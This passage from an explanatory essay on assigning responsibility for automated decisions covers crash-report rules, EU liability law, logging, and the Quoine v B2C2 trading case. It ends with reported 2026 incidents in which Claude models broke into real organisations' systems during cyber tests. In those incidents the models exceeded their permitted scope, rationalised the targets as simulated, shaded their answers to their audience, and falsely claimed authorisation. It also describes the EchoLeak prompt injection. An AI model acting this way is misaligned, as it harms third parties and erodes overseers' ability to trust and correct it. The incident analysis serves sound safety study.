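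In the United States, NHTSA's order applies if an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of a crash that caused injury or damage. In 2023 companies had a day to report a crash like this one, a deadline NHTSA extended to five days in June 2025. The reports are useful for finding patterns. NHTSA has used them to compare impact speeds with speed limits in about 1,400 crashes, and found that cars with the system on were most often stopped or slowing when they crashed. But companies choose what to write in the reports, so Cruise could leave out the dragging. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that the amount of detail varied substantially between companies and proposed a common template.

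### When records are missing

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive gives companies a reason to produce their logs. It covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask a court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker does not, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

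Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can rebut all these presumptions. A claimant injured like the woman in San Francisco would need this help, because she would have to separate the harm done by the Nissan, by the Cruise car's impact and by the dragging.

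The directive imposes liability without fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, even if no one acted unreasonably. A court could therefore order compensation without deciding whether the engineers' rule for side impacts was careless.

The disclosure duty covers only evidence the maker has, so a company that never recorded its software's inferences has nothing to disclose. The directive's preamble partly addresses this by saying that a product should be presumed defective if it lacks logging required by law. But the presumption applies only if another law requires the logging, and the AI Act's logging duty is delayed and vague.

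American federal courts are more lenient towards careless losses. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit. If it fails to do so and the lost data can't be replaced, the judge may order measures to cure any resulting harm to the other side. The judge may tell jurors to presume the data was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

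Suppose a company deletes all logs after 30 days and receives a complaint on day 40 that it had no reason to expect. It has probably broken no duty under Rule 37(e). The rule also applies only to records that were lost, not to records that nobody made. It protects companies from ruin over an honest mistake, but it also gives them a reason to keep records only briefly. The European presumption has the opposite weakness, because a maker could lose a case over a sound product after mislaying a file. A fixed retention period after any detected collision would reduce both problems, because everyone would know in advance what to keep.

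### What a log needs

To judge whether a machine's decision was reasonable, an investigator has to know what information was available, what the system inferred from it and what else it could have done. That takes at least six kinds of record:

| Record | Example from the Cruise car | What is impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Camera, lidar and wheel data | Telling whether the woman was visible to the sensors |
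| Inferences, with confidence | "Side impact", and how likely the software rated it | Telling a near-certain error from a guess, or checking calibration |
| Rejected options | The emergency stop | Showing whether the system considered a safer act, and why it lost |
| Software version | The exact program and map | Re-running the decision, or finding other cars with the same fault |
| Settings | The rule that side impacts lead to pulling over | Separating the designers' choices from the system's inference |
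| Clock | Times to a hundredth of a second | Working out the order of events and how long the system had |

A complete set of records also lets an engineer test whether an error changed the car's decision. Exponent called the mislabelled lane edge a contributing factor. An engineer could correct the map, run the decision again with the same software and other inputs, and see whether the car would have stayed where it was. The test requires the original software version because another version might decide differently.

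The record of rejected options is the hardest to obtain. A planner that scores several manoeuvres can store the scores, but a neural network that turns camera images directly into steering may never produce a list of alternatives. Investigators could still rerun such a network with altered inputs if the company had kept the exact version.

The first two records are of little use without each other. If the Cruise log had contained only the inference, investigators would have known that the software registered a side impact but not that a side camera had the woman's legs in view. If it had contained only the video, they would have had to guess what the software had inferred. Similarly, the altitude recorded on the Vincennes mattered because investigators could compare it with what the crew had reported.

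### Records for AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers using tools such as browsers and email, also need such records, but no vehicle regulator oversees them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that companies keep three kinds of information. The first is an activity log of all of the agent's inputs and outputs, including its instructions, the web pages it read, its chain of thought (the text in which the model reasons before it acts) and its actions. The second is documentation of the system and its changes, and the third is details of each tool, such as its permissions and any errors it returned.

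They would put only some of this in the incident report: the exact version of the system, its non-sensitive settings, the tools involved and a redacted log. The company would keep the full log and show it to investigators on request. In serious cases, it would also let investigators re-run the same version of the model under controlled conditions.

Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. From the public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's own or had recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two failures need different fixes, and the log might show which one occurred. They caution that a written chain of thought does not always match the reasoning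 that produced the action, which limits the value of transcripts as evidence.

Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that a company would extend after an incident, or from the outset for riskier work such as handling money. They cite Anthropic's policy at the time, which was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. If a harm came to light after a few months, there might therefore be no record of it.

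### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

The strongest objection to detailed logs is privacy. A robotaxi films everyone it passes, and an agent's log may contain its user's emails and passwords. Protecting privacy can also slow an investigation. A contractor who photographed the San Francisco scene was told to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures to the usual channel, and he believed this was to protect the injured woman. Redaction helps with published reports but can destroy the evidence in a log, since a private email may be what misled the agent. Companies could instead encrypt full logs, delete them on schedule and release them only for a recorded incident. They could also keep a list of who opened what, which Cruise's photograph database did not have.

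Storage cost matters most for raw inputs. Suppose a car produces one gigabyte of sensor data a second and drives for ten hours a day. Keeping everything for six months would take about 6,500 terabytes per car. Keeping one minute around each of ten unusual events a day would take about 108 terabytes, less than 2% as much, but it works only if the software detects the events. Cruise's car registered a collision, though it got the location of the impact wrong, so the system gave the data priority. A car that did not register hitting someone might overwrite the evidence. Triggers that don't depend on the main software, such as an accelerometer or a passenger's complaint, would reduce that risk.

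Trade secrets are a poor reason not to keep a log, because limiting who sees it can protect them. Courts applying the Product Liability Directive can order disclosure while protecting secrets, and a regulator can read a full log in confidence. The public copy of Exponent's analysis omits the car's software version, many of the rules for choosing a stopping manoeuvre and most of the pages on how the software perceived the woman before the impact. Some of that may be valuable to competitors, but an outside engineer would need some of the same pages to check Exponent's finding that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan.

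## Quoine v B2C2: what a trading program can be said to have known

Both sides in Quoine v B2C2, a Singapore lawsuit over cryptocurrency trades, had left the trading to software. The Cruise investigators had to reconstruct what the car's software had inferred, but these two sides agreed on most of what their programs had done. The judges still disagreed about its legal effect. The case also differed from the shooting cases, where a mistake of fact might excuse the person who made it, because one side wanted to keep the profit from the other side's mistake.

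### How the price rose 250-fold

The Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019) sets out the events in detail. Quoine ran an exchange where people traded one cryptocurrency for another, such as bitcoin for ether. Quoine was also the exchange's main market maker, continually offering both to buy and to sell so that other traders had someone to trade with. A program placed these orders using prices from four outside exchanges.

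On 13 April 2017 Quoine's staff changed some passwords for security but forgot to make the matching changes to this program. It could no longer fetch outside prices, so it stopped placing orders for ether. Nobody noticed, because the alert for such failures was switched off. Over the next six days traders gradually used up the remaining orders.

This mattered to two traders, the firm Pulsar and Yu Tomita, who had both borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software constantly estimated what they would have to pay to buy that ether back at the prices then on offer. Suppose a trader owes 100 ether and has 6 bitcoin as security. If 100 ether are on sale at 0.04 bitcoin each, the debt costs 4 bitcoin to repay. If only 50 are on sale at that price and the next 50 cost 0.10 bitcoin each, the debt costs 7 bitcoin to repay, and the trader appears unable to pay even though the price on other exchanges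 has not moved.

At 11:31 pm GMT on 19 April the software calculated that Pulsar's security was too low and began buying ether for it at the best price available. The first purchases cost about 0.04 bitcoin each, the normal rate. When Quoine's old offers ran out, the software bought from other traders at between 0.05 and 1 bitcoin. At 11:52 new offers appeared at about 10 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the normal rate, and the software accepted those too. It then bought ether for Tomita. The software never checked whether the buyers could pay, and the exchange deducted more than 3,000 bitcoin from Pulsar's account, which held 13.5.

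The offers at 10 bitcoin came from B2C2, an English trading firm. Maxime Boonen, one of its founders, had written almost all of its trading software, which normally calculated a price from the 20 best orders on the exchange. If there were too few orders, the calculation would fail and the program would stop, so Boonen had given it a fixed fallback price of 10 bitcoin for selling ether.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the rough dollar rates in B2C2's own software, the bitcoin was worth $3.7 million and the ether about $15,000. B2C2 emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day, and B2C2 sued.

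### Looking for someone who knew

Under Quoine's user agreement, a filled order was irreversible. Quoine had warned in a risk notice on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that the notice was not part of the contract. Quoine therefore relied mainly on the law of mistake.

A mistake by one side does not usually undo a contract. Singapore law has two exceptions. The contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew. A court can also set a contract aside under the more flexible rules of equity if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. In the leading case, a website listed printers at an absurdly low price by mistake, and buyers ordered hundreds of them, realising the price was wrong. In B2C2's case, nobody on either side knew of the trades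 until they were over.

The trial judge, Simon Thorley, looked at the programmer's state of mind. He compared the trading software to a kitchen blender, which does what someone has set it up to do. For a blender, a court would ask what the cook intended when switching it on, but for trading software it would ask what the programmer had in mind. The case therefore depended on what Boonen was thinking when he set the fallback at 10 in June 2016.

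Quoine accused Boonen of setting a trap. The fallback price had once been close to infinity, then about 50 bitcoin. Boonen admitted that he lowered it to 10 partly so that exchanges would not reject the orders. The software also limited how much ether it would sell in one order but not how much bitcoin it could receive. Boonen said that ether was new and risky, and that he wanted a price B2C2 "would not regret" if someone accepted it. Thorley believed him and found the programming "opportunistic" but not "sinister". He found that Boonen had mainly wanted to protect the firm, thought such a trade unlikely and had not considered in any detail how it might happen.

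That finding fits the evidence, but the software could have kept running without sending out the offers. On the buying side it also calculated orders from a fallback price, then discarded them as too small. It held dollar values for bitcoin and ether, which implied an ether price of about 0.042 bitcoin. A simple check against that price would have flagged an offer at 10 bitcoin. B2C2 took little care to protect its trading partners, but contract law did not require it to.

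### The majority and the programmer's mind

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the trial judge's ruling on the contract by four votes to one. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, agreed that the programmer's knowledge was what mattered but extended the period in which a court should examine it to run from the writing of the program until the trade. A programmer who later learns of a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it therefore cannot rely on having been innocent at the start.

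Under the majority's test, a court asks whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that the offer would "only ever" attract someone who had made a mistake, and whether the programmer meant to profit from that mistake. Boonen, the programmer, was not acting to take advantage of a mistake, and no evidence showed that he had learned of Quoine's fault before the trades.

Read literally, the words "only ever" would clear a programmer who expected 99 out of 100 such trades to result from someone's error. But the next paragraph of the judgment is looser, and covers a programmer who foresaw that a mistake "might arise" and designed the program to exploit it. The looser version seems better, because someone who designs a program to exploit mistakes rarely knows that every resulting trade will involve one.

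The majority also held that the buyers had mistakenly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract. This holding alone might have been enough to defeat the claim that the trades were void, so the reasoning about Boonen's knowledge was arguably not essential to that part of the ruling.

Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting in person just before the deal. The majority called this artificial, because the traders had chosen to deal through software and had not bargained for a last look at the terms. A practical argument for holding Quoine to the trades is that it could have prevented the loss far more easily than B2C2. Thorley listed seven precautions Quoine had missed, including a block on abnormal prices, a check that the buyers could pay and a properly drafted cancellation clause, which Quoine added in September 2017.

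### Lord Mance's reasonable trader

Jonathan Mance, formerly a judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. He considered the answer obvious, because the price of ether had not jumped 250-fold anywhere else, and B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges whose prices showed this.

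The judges drew opposite conclusions from B2C2's email. The majority discounted it because Boonen sent it after the trades, and added that he would hardly have reacted that way if he had planned to exploit a breakdown. Mance took it as proof that B2C2 recognised the error as soon as a person looked at the trades.

Mance relies on what people learned afterwards to decide only whether B2C2 may keep the money, not whether Boonen was to blame. Information from the next morning is a fair basis for that decision, and the prices on other exchanges were available during the night anyway. Kamin and Rachlinski found hindsight bias in their drawbridge experiment, but their jurors were deciding a different question, whether the city had been careless.

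Mance would have let a court undo the trades if that harmed no one else, rather than treating them as void from the start. This limit matters because software can pass on a gain while people are asleep. B2C2's program sold slightly under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that those sales prevented a reversal, but similar sales might in another case.

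His test also gives no figure for how abnormal a price must be. Earlier that night, Pulsar had paid other traders up to 1 bitcoin, about 25 times the normal rate. A reasonable trader would probably call that an error too, but might hesitate at 0.05, only a quarter above normal. The majority's approach makes it easier to predict whether a trade will stand, but Mance's gives the fairer result here, since B2C2 had no good claim to a windfall it immediately recognised as the product of a breakdown.

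### A fallback that nobody chose

Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a program on years of market records and rewarded it for profit. In some of those records, forced buyers paid very high prices when few offers were left. After training, the program offers ether at 10 bitcoin whenever the exchange runs short of offers, although nobody typed in that number or thought about such a shortage. The same fault at Quoine then leads to the same trades.

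Both courts tied their reasoning to "deterministic" programs, and Thorley expressly left open how the law should treat artificial intelligence that might be said to have "a mind of its own". The Court of Appeal defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input, and added that B2C2's software could not develop its own responses to new conditions. A trained program with fixed settings and no random choices fits the first description but may not fit the second, because its responses came from training and not from a programmer's instructions. The second description is the one that matters, because the court examined Boonen's mind on the basis that he had chosen what the software would do.

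If a court applied the majority's test to the engineers anyway, the result would depend on how much they had found out:

| How the seller's program came to offer ether at 10 bitcoin | Is the majority's knowledge test met? | Would Mance allow a reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer chose the price as a safeguard | No, as the court held | Yes |
| A programmer chose it to profit from broken exchanges | Probably | Yes |
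| The program learned it, and nobody noticed | Probably not | Yes |
| The program learned it, and staff saw this in tests and left it running to profit from errors | Probably | Yes |

The third row gives firms a reason not to test their programs. A firm that simulated an outage before using the program would learn about the price and might have to give up trades it could have kept by skipping the test. The law partly addresses this, because a court can treat deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge. Ordinary carelessness is harder to address. Equity covers people who should have known, but it also requires unconscionable conduct, which under earlier Singapore case law must rest on facts the person did know. The majority acknowledged this tension but did not resolve it.

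Engineers could re-run the trained program on altered market data to find out what triggers the price. If it asked for 10 bitcoin only when forced buyers were likely, it would be doing what Quoine accused Boonen of planning, although no one had planned it. That would explain the behaviour without showing that any person knew of it. (Whether an AI model can itself hold a belief is a separate question.)

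Mance's test has the considerable advantage of giving the same answer however a firm built its program. But it works best when people can recognise an error. A trained program may set a strange price for a good reason that a human trader would miss. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the law reform body for England and Wales, describes how expert observers thought one of AlphaGo's moves in the board game Go was unwise until it proved successful. There was no such doubt in Quoine, where the price was 250 times that on every other exchange. But if an asset trades in only one place, a court might have nothing to compare the price with.

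### Criticism and law reform

Clifford Chance's *Legal considerations around smart contracts* (2021) criticises the court for deciding that the contracts were "made" when the traders started their programs. That seems to misread the majority, who said that a contract formed when one program accepted the other's offer. They looked to an earlier date only when assessing knowledge. Castle (2022), in *Smart Contracts*, uses the case to show how two programs can trade without human intervention, and reports that the Law Commission had generally found the common law adequate for automated contracts.

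That confidence is harder to sustain when programs learn their behaviour. In a 2025 UNSW Law Journal article, Cheong and Zou warn that contracts made by machine-learning systems may produce exploitative results that existing remedies cannot address. They look for possible solutions in sources such as the US Uniform Commercial Code.

The Law Commission's 2025 paper describes a similar gap in criminal law. Its example is a company whose AI system sends investors messages that no human checks, and learns that false statements attract more money. The company commits a crime if it knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were. The Law Commission points out that this depends on what the relevant people knew, not what the system knew, and thinks that both knowledge and recklessness could be hard to prove. It proposes no reform and notes that a gap in liability is not always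 a defect. Mance's approach would be a poor way to fill this gap, because it is unfair to convict someone who did nothing wrong, even though it is fair to take back a windfall from them.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), has gone further with a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. It covers deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. Under an optional article, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

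In this case, the surprising action would be the purchase of ether for Pulsar at 250 times the normal rate. Pulsar could probably show that it could not reasonably have expected this, although Quoine's risk notice warned of very unfavourable prices. It is harder to decide what B2C2 should have known, because the article does not specify when to judge this. If a court judges it when B2C2 tries to keep the bitcoin, B2C2's email shows that it should have known, and the result matches Mance's. If the relevant time is the moment of the trade, the court must again ask what people should have known while they were asleep. Either way, a court could apply the article to a trained program, because the article does not require a programmer to have chosen the price.

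Businesses can also address the problem in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for the European Law Institute, prepared in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The May 2026 version still awaits the institute's approval. An exchange's own terms could supply the figure missing from Mance's test, for example by cancelling any trade at more than twice the average price on five named exchanges. Such a rule would treat written and learned programs alike, and nobody would need to reconstruct what a programmer was thinking a year earlier.

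## Claude models break into real systems during tests: deciding what an AI agent believed

The judges in Quoine v B2C2 examined the programmer's state of mind because he had chosen what his software would do, but nobody chose what four Claude models did during security tests in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the models, had told each one that it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had left the internet accessible, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic then had to decide whether the models had made an honest mistake, and it changed its answer within six weeks.

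### Hours of unsupervised work

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model had to find secret data hidden in a fictional company's systems. An outside firm built all the exercises, and the instructions did not say which systems were off limits. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, which is normal for such tests.

| Model | What led it outside | What it did there | How it described its targets |
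|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A clue in the exercise pointed to a public software registry | Published harmful code that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Its assigned target shut down automatically | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Parts of a replica internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
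| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target had almost the same name as a real company | Copied user records and, in the worst run, deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke its own target and could not quit | Entered an outside machine and read one person's data | Part of the exercise |

In its assessment of 9 September 2026, Anthropic says that the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. No human approved individual steps, so the break-ins were autonomous actions. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, an average of one every 20 to 65 seconds, depending on the length of its run. It settled on its plan by about action 70 and published the harmful code around action 1,400. If it worked at a steady pace, it had at least seven hours between those points to reconsider. The allowance that courts make for an officer's split-second judgment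 therefore does not apply, even though the individual steps were fast.

The harm was smaller than it might have been. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that deliberately install new code to inspect it. That was luck, because Mythos 5 had no control over who installed the package.

### From a false belief to biased reasoning

In its first account of the break-ins, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic treated them much as a court might treat a mistake of fact. According to Anthropic, the models acted on a "false belief" that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, and they held it "arguably reasonably". Such exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic target was not clear evidence of a real one. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than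 to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its makers intend.

In September Anthropic withdrew much of this. It wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on the basis of Claude's own statements. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify what one is already doing) and recklessness (a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task).

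The July account already included some of the awkward evidence, reporting that Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay" and had then reasoned past that objection. So the conclusion changed mainly because Anthropic stopped treating the model's explanation as proof. Courts face the same difficulty when a police officer says he was afraid. The Fifth Circuit had little besides Roberto Felix's own testimony about why he jumped onto Ashtian Barnes's car, whereas Anthropic could question the model thousands of times and rerun the event.

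The September assessment also added the Opus 4.6 incident from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### What the model wrote and what it answered

Reading a model's chain of thought is the most direct way to find out what it believed. Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, but for poor reasons. One was that the computers' clocks showed a date in 2026, which was correct. When security scanners began installing its package, the model took them for scripted actors.

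A model does not write down everything that affects its actions, and a written reason may be an excuse. Anthropic therefore checked how well Mythos 5 had read the evidence by showing separate copies of the model each output from the run, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly said the system was real only three times, for about 1% of its actions. It described what it saw as simulated for 72% of its actions and did not address the question for the other 27%.

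Part of this gap has an innocent explanation. Anthropic asked the copies a direct question, while the model in the run had to raise it unprompted. That model had also been told there was no internet, which gave it a base rate, much like the briefing about guns in W80's case. Suppose this instruction made a simulation 99% likely, and that a real system was twice as likely as a simulated one to produce each realistic output. A single output would raise the chance that the system was real from 1% to only 2%. But seven independent outputs would raise it to 56%, and the model saw hundreds of outputs.

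However, the outputs were not fully independent evidence, because a perfect replica of the internet would have produced all of them. Anyone who accepts the theory that the internet was a replica can therefore dismiss any amount of such evidence. Its weakness is that hardly anyone would build such a replica for one exercise. Mythos 5 never tested the theory systematically.

Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and inserted a question, as if a supervisor had interrupted. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. This share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero when the model published the package, so the model had become more confident that it wasn't affecting real systems as the evidence to the contrary grew.

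The answers depended on how Anthropic asked. An open question such as "What's going on?" often got a different reply from a pointed question about the internet. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that the operators would not read, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers instead of 13%. The effect is modest, but it suggests that the model adjusted its answers to its audience.

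When the model admitted some risk, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%.

Neither a 5% nor a 1% chance that the target was real would have justified going ahead. Under the threshold rule, a 5% chance is acceptable only if attacking a real target is less than 19 times as bad as needlessly abandoning an exercise. At 1%, the limit is 99 times. Little is lost by abandoning an exercise, but a break-in can seriously harm a stranger. The step the model was defending was, as it wrote, only preparatory. Still, a judge could condemn the eventual attack without deciding what the model really believed, because even the confidence it stated was too low to justify attacking.

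### Looking inside the model

Two interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, gave weaker evidence. A natural language autoencoder translates a pattern of activity into a paragraph of English. The template lens scores how closely a pattern resembles the one that usually precedes a given word.

Mythos 5 referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions. In 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's text indicated that the surroundings were real, although the model had not written this. The template lens found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences about a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Both results are consistent with the model having doubts that it did not express.

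Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own. The autoencoder can invent things, and the lens yields only single words. Some of the autoencoder's texts described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but that description fits any model arguing that its target is fake, whether or not the model believes the argument. It would also help to know how often the tool reports a real environment when the model is in a simulation. If that rate were also about 19%, the result would not be evidence of what the model believed.

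### Running the decision again

Resampling lets investigators come close to replaying a language model's decision. They restart the model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after editing the evidence, and count how often it takes each action over many attempts. Nobody could replay the morning of the Vincennes shootdown this way to find out whether Captain Rogers would have fired without the false report of a descent.

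Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 at action 67, just before it committed to publishing the package, and added technical details that pointed to a real system. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Its behaviour did not clearly change, and it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays with or without the added evidence. In one replay it wrote that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

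Anthropic then inserted a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet. After reading it, the model never used its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

A model that did not care at all whether its target was real would have ignored that line too. Mythos 5 seems instead to have presumed that a target was fake until someone proved otherwise, much as the crew of the Vincennes presumed that an unidentified aircraft was hostile. Each presumption put the burden of proof on people who could be harmed and did not know they had anything to prove.

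Habit also contributed to the harmful actions. Near the points where Mythos 5 took them, Anthropic inserted a reminder to deal only with systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when three of its own steps came in between.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between them. In another experiment from action 67, which covered only one step and counted slightly different behaviour, Mythos 5 went ahead about 77% of the time. Other models graded most of the results, and in the longer replays a Claude model made up the outside systems' responses. The replays also began partway through a run, so the model may have been continuing a course it had already taken. Because these faults affect both the edited and unedited replays, comparing the two is still informative.

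### The British incident

Even explicit notice does not always work. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project, using fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

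The model's written reasoning was more candid this time. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it concluding that the site hosting the project was "genuinely real", yet the model still seems to have treated the developers as part of the test. AISI then replayed the situation with a summary stating that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation. This did not lower the attack rate, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

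Timing may explain much of the apparent contradiction with Anthropic's September result. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's replays of the British incident, a warning about harm to real people cut the attack rate from 83% to 13% if the model read it before starting. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when researchers added explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. In September, Anthropic had given the explicit notice just before the model committed to its plan, when it was easier to stop.

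In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report that the model frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This behaviour is harder to explain as a mistake. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in tests as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation, which is roughly the opposite of what Anthropic's July account did.

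### Mistakes about permission

Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company in 89% of its answers to inserted questions, but it was wrong about having permission. In 75% of answers it claimed to be authorised, usually because it could reach the company from the exercise's network and the names matched. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model conceded every time that it had none.

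Resampling suggests that the mistake mattered. Opus 4.7 acted against the company in about 69% of unedited replays. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). Adding a notice that forbade access cut the figure to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions were reading rather than tampering. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

This suggests testing a stated belief by changing the evidence for it and seeing whether the conduct changes too. Opus 4.7's belief that it had permission passes this test, but Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation passes only when the contrary evidence is explicit and arrives early.

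The internal research model is an intermediate case. It spent about 50,000 tokens (small chunks of text) testing whether the internet it had found was real, and wrongly concluded that it was not. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of its evidence pointed to a real system, while its own reasoning at the time had treated only 31% that way. But the model did act on its conclusion. In replays, it always backed off when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never when Anthropic wrote that the internet was simulated. Under English self-defence law, its belief looks honest but unreasonable.

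In July Anthropic had been reassured that this model stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. In replays from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the chance of stopping was 5.5% in each stretch of ten actions, independent of the others, the model would have needed about 125 more actions to have a better than even chance of stopping. If whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never have stopped. The one good outcome was therefore weak evidence about the model's character, just as a single flood doesn't show whether a city was negligent.

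Two of the models also lacked a proper way to quit. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task after breaking its own target, but the test software did not accept the command. It tried seven more times during the run. Anthropic replayed the internal model's run and offered it an approved way to stop at the point where its target had disappeared. The model quit within four steps every time. Nothing forced either model to attack strangers, but the test designers had made it harder to quit, which was the reasonable alternative.

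### Reckless and negligent

Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a tendency, which it measures over many replays. Legal recklessness, as in the debate over the Minab strike, usually depends on what one person knew on one occasion. A model could be reckless in Anthropic's sense without being aware of any risk.

Mythos 5 also comes close to being reckless in the legal sense. It raised the possibility of a real attack without prompting, and soon afterwards it usually acknowledged the possibility when asked. But it also wrote that it had dismissed the risk, and a person who honestly dismisses a risk is normally careless, not reckless. A court would ask whether the dismissal was honest. If a human defendant lowered their estimate of the danger whenever someone questioned it, that would count heavily against their honesty. It is less clear what this pattern shows about a model, whose answers can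 change with small differences in wording. Anthropic says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

Anthropic also calls Mythos 5's assessment of its situation "negligent", because the model never tested whether its surroundings were real, even when its plan led it to do things that didn't belong in an exercise, such as looking for cryptocurrency. This use of the word is closer to the legal meaning, since the model skipped an easy check despite the risk of serious harm. The internal model did check but misread the results, while Opus 4.7 rarely considered whether it had permission.

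Replays with other models give some evidence of what a more careful model would have done. Anthropic gave them Mythos 5's record up to action 67 and let each take one step. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined to continue every time, and most of the others declined in more than half of their replays, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23%. The comparison is imperfect because the other models were continuing a run they had not started. Anthropic also suggested in July that a human participant would probably have realised the registry was real, but it reported no test of this. A simple test would be to give the same record to professional security testers.

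The legal terms still do not fully fit a model, which cannot owe a duty, so a court would look at what people did. The break-ins began in January, and nobody at Anthropic or its partner noticed them until July. Anthropic found three of the four incidents within a day of starting to look. It concedes that checking the connections before the tests, or watching the logs during them, might have prevented the break-ins. Those precautions seem to require little effort, and would have seemed so before the tests.

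A decision about training is easier to defend. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded for accepting failure. The version without this practice scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. At the time, Anthropic had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped. Someone judging only on that information might well have made the same choice.

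### METR's access to the OpenAI incident

Anthropic was investigating its own products, although it published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. Outside investigators are more independent, but they depend on what a company lets them see. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran into this problem when it examined a larger incident at OpenAI.

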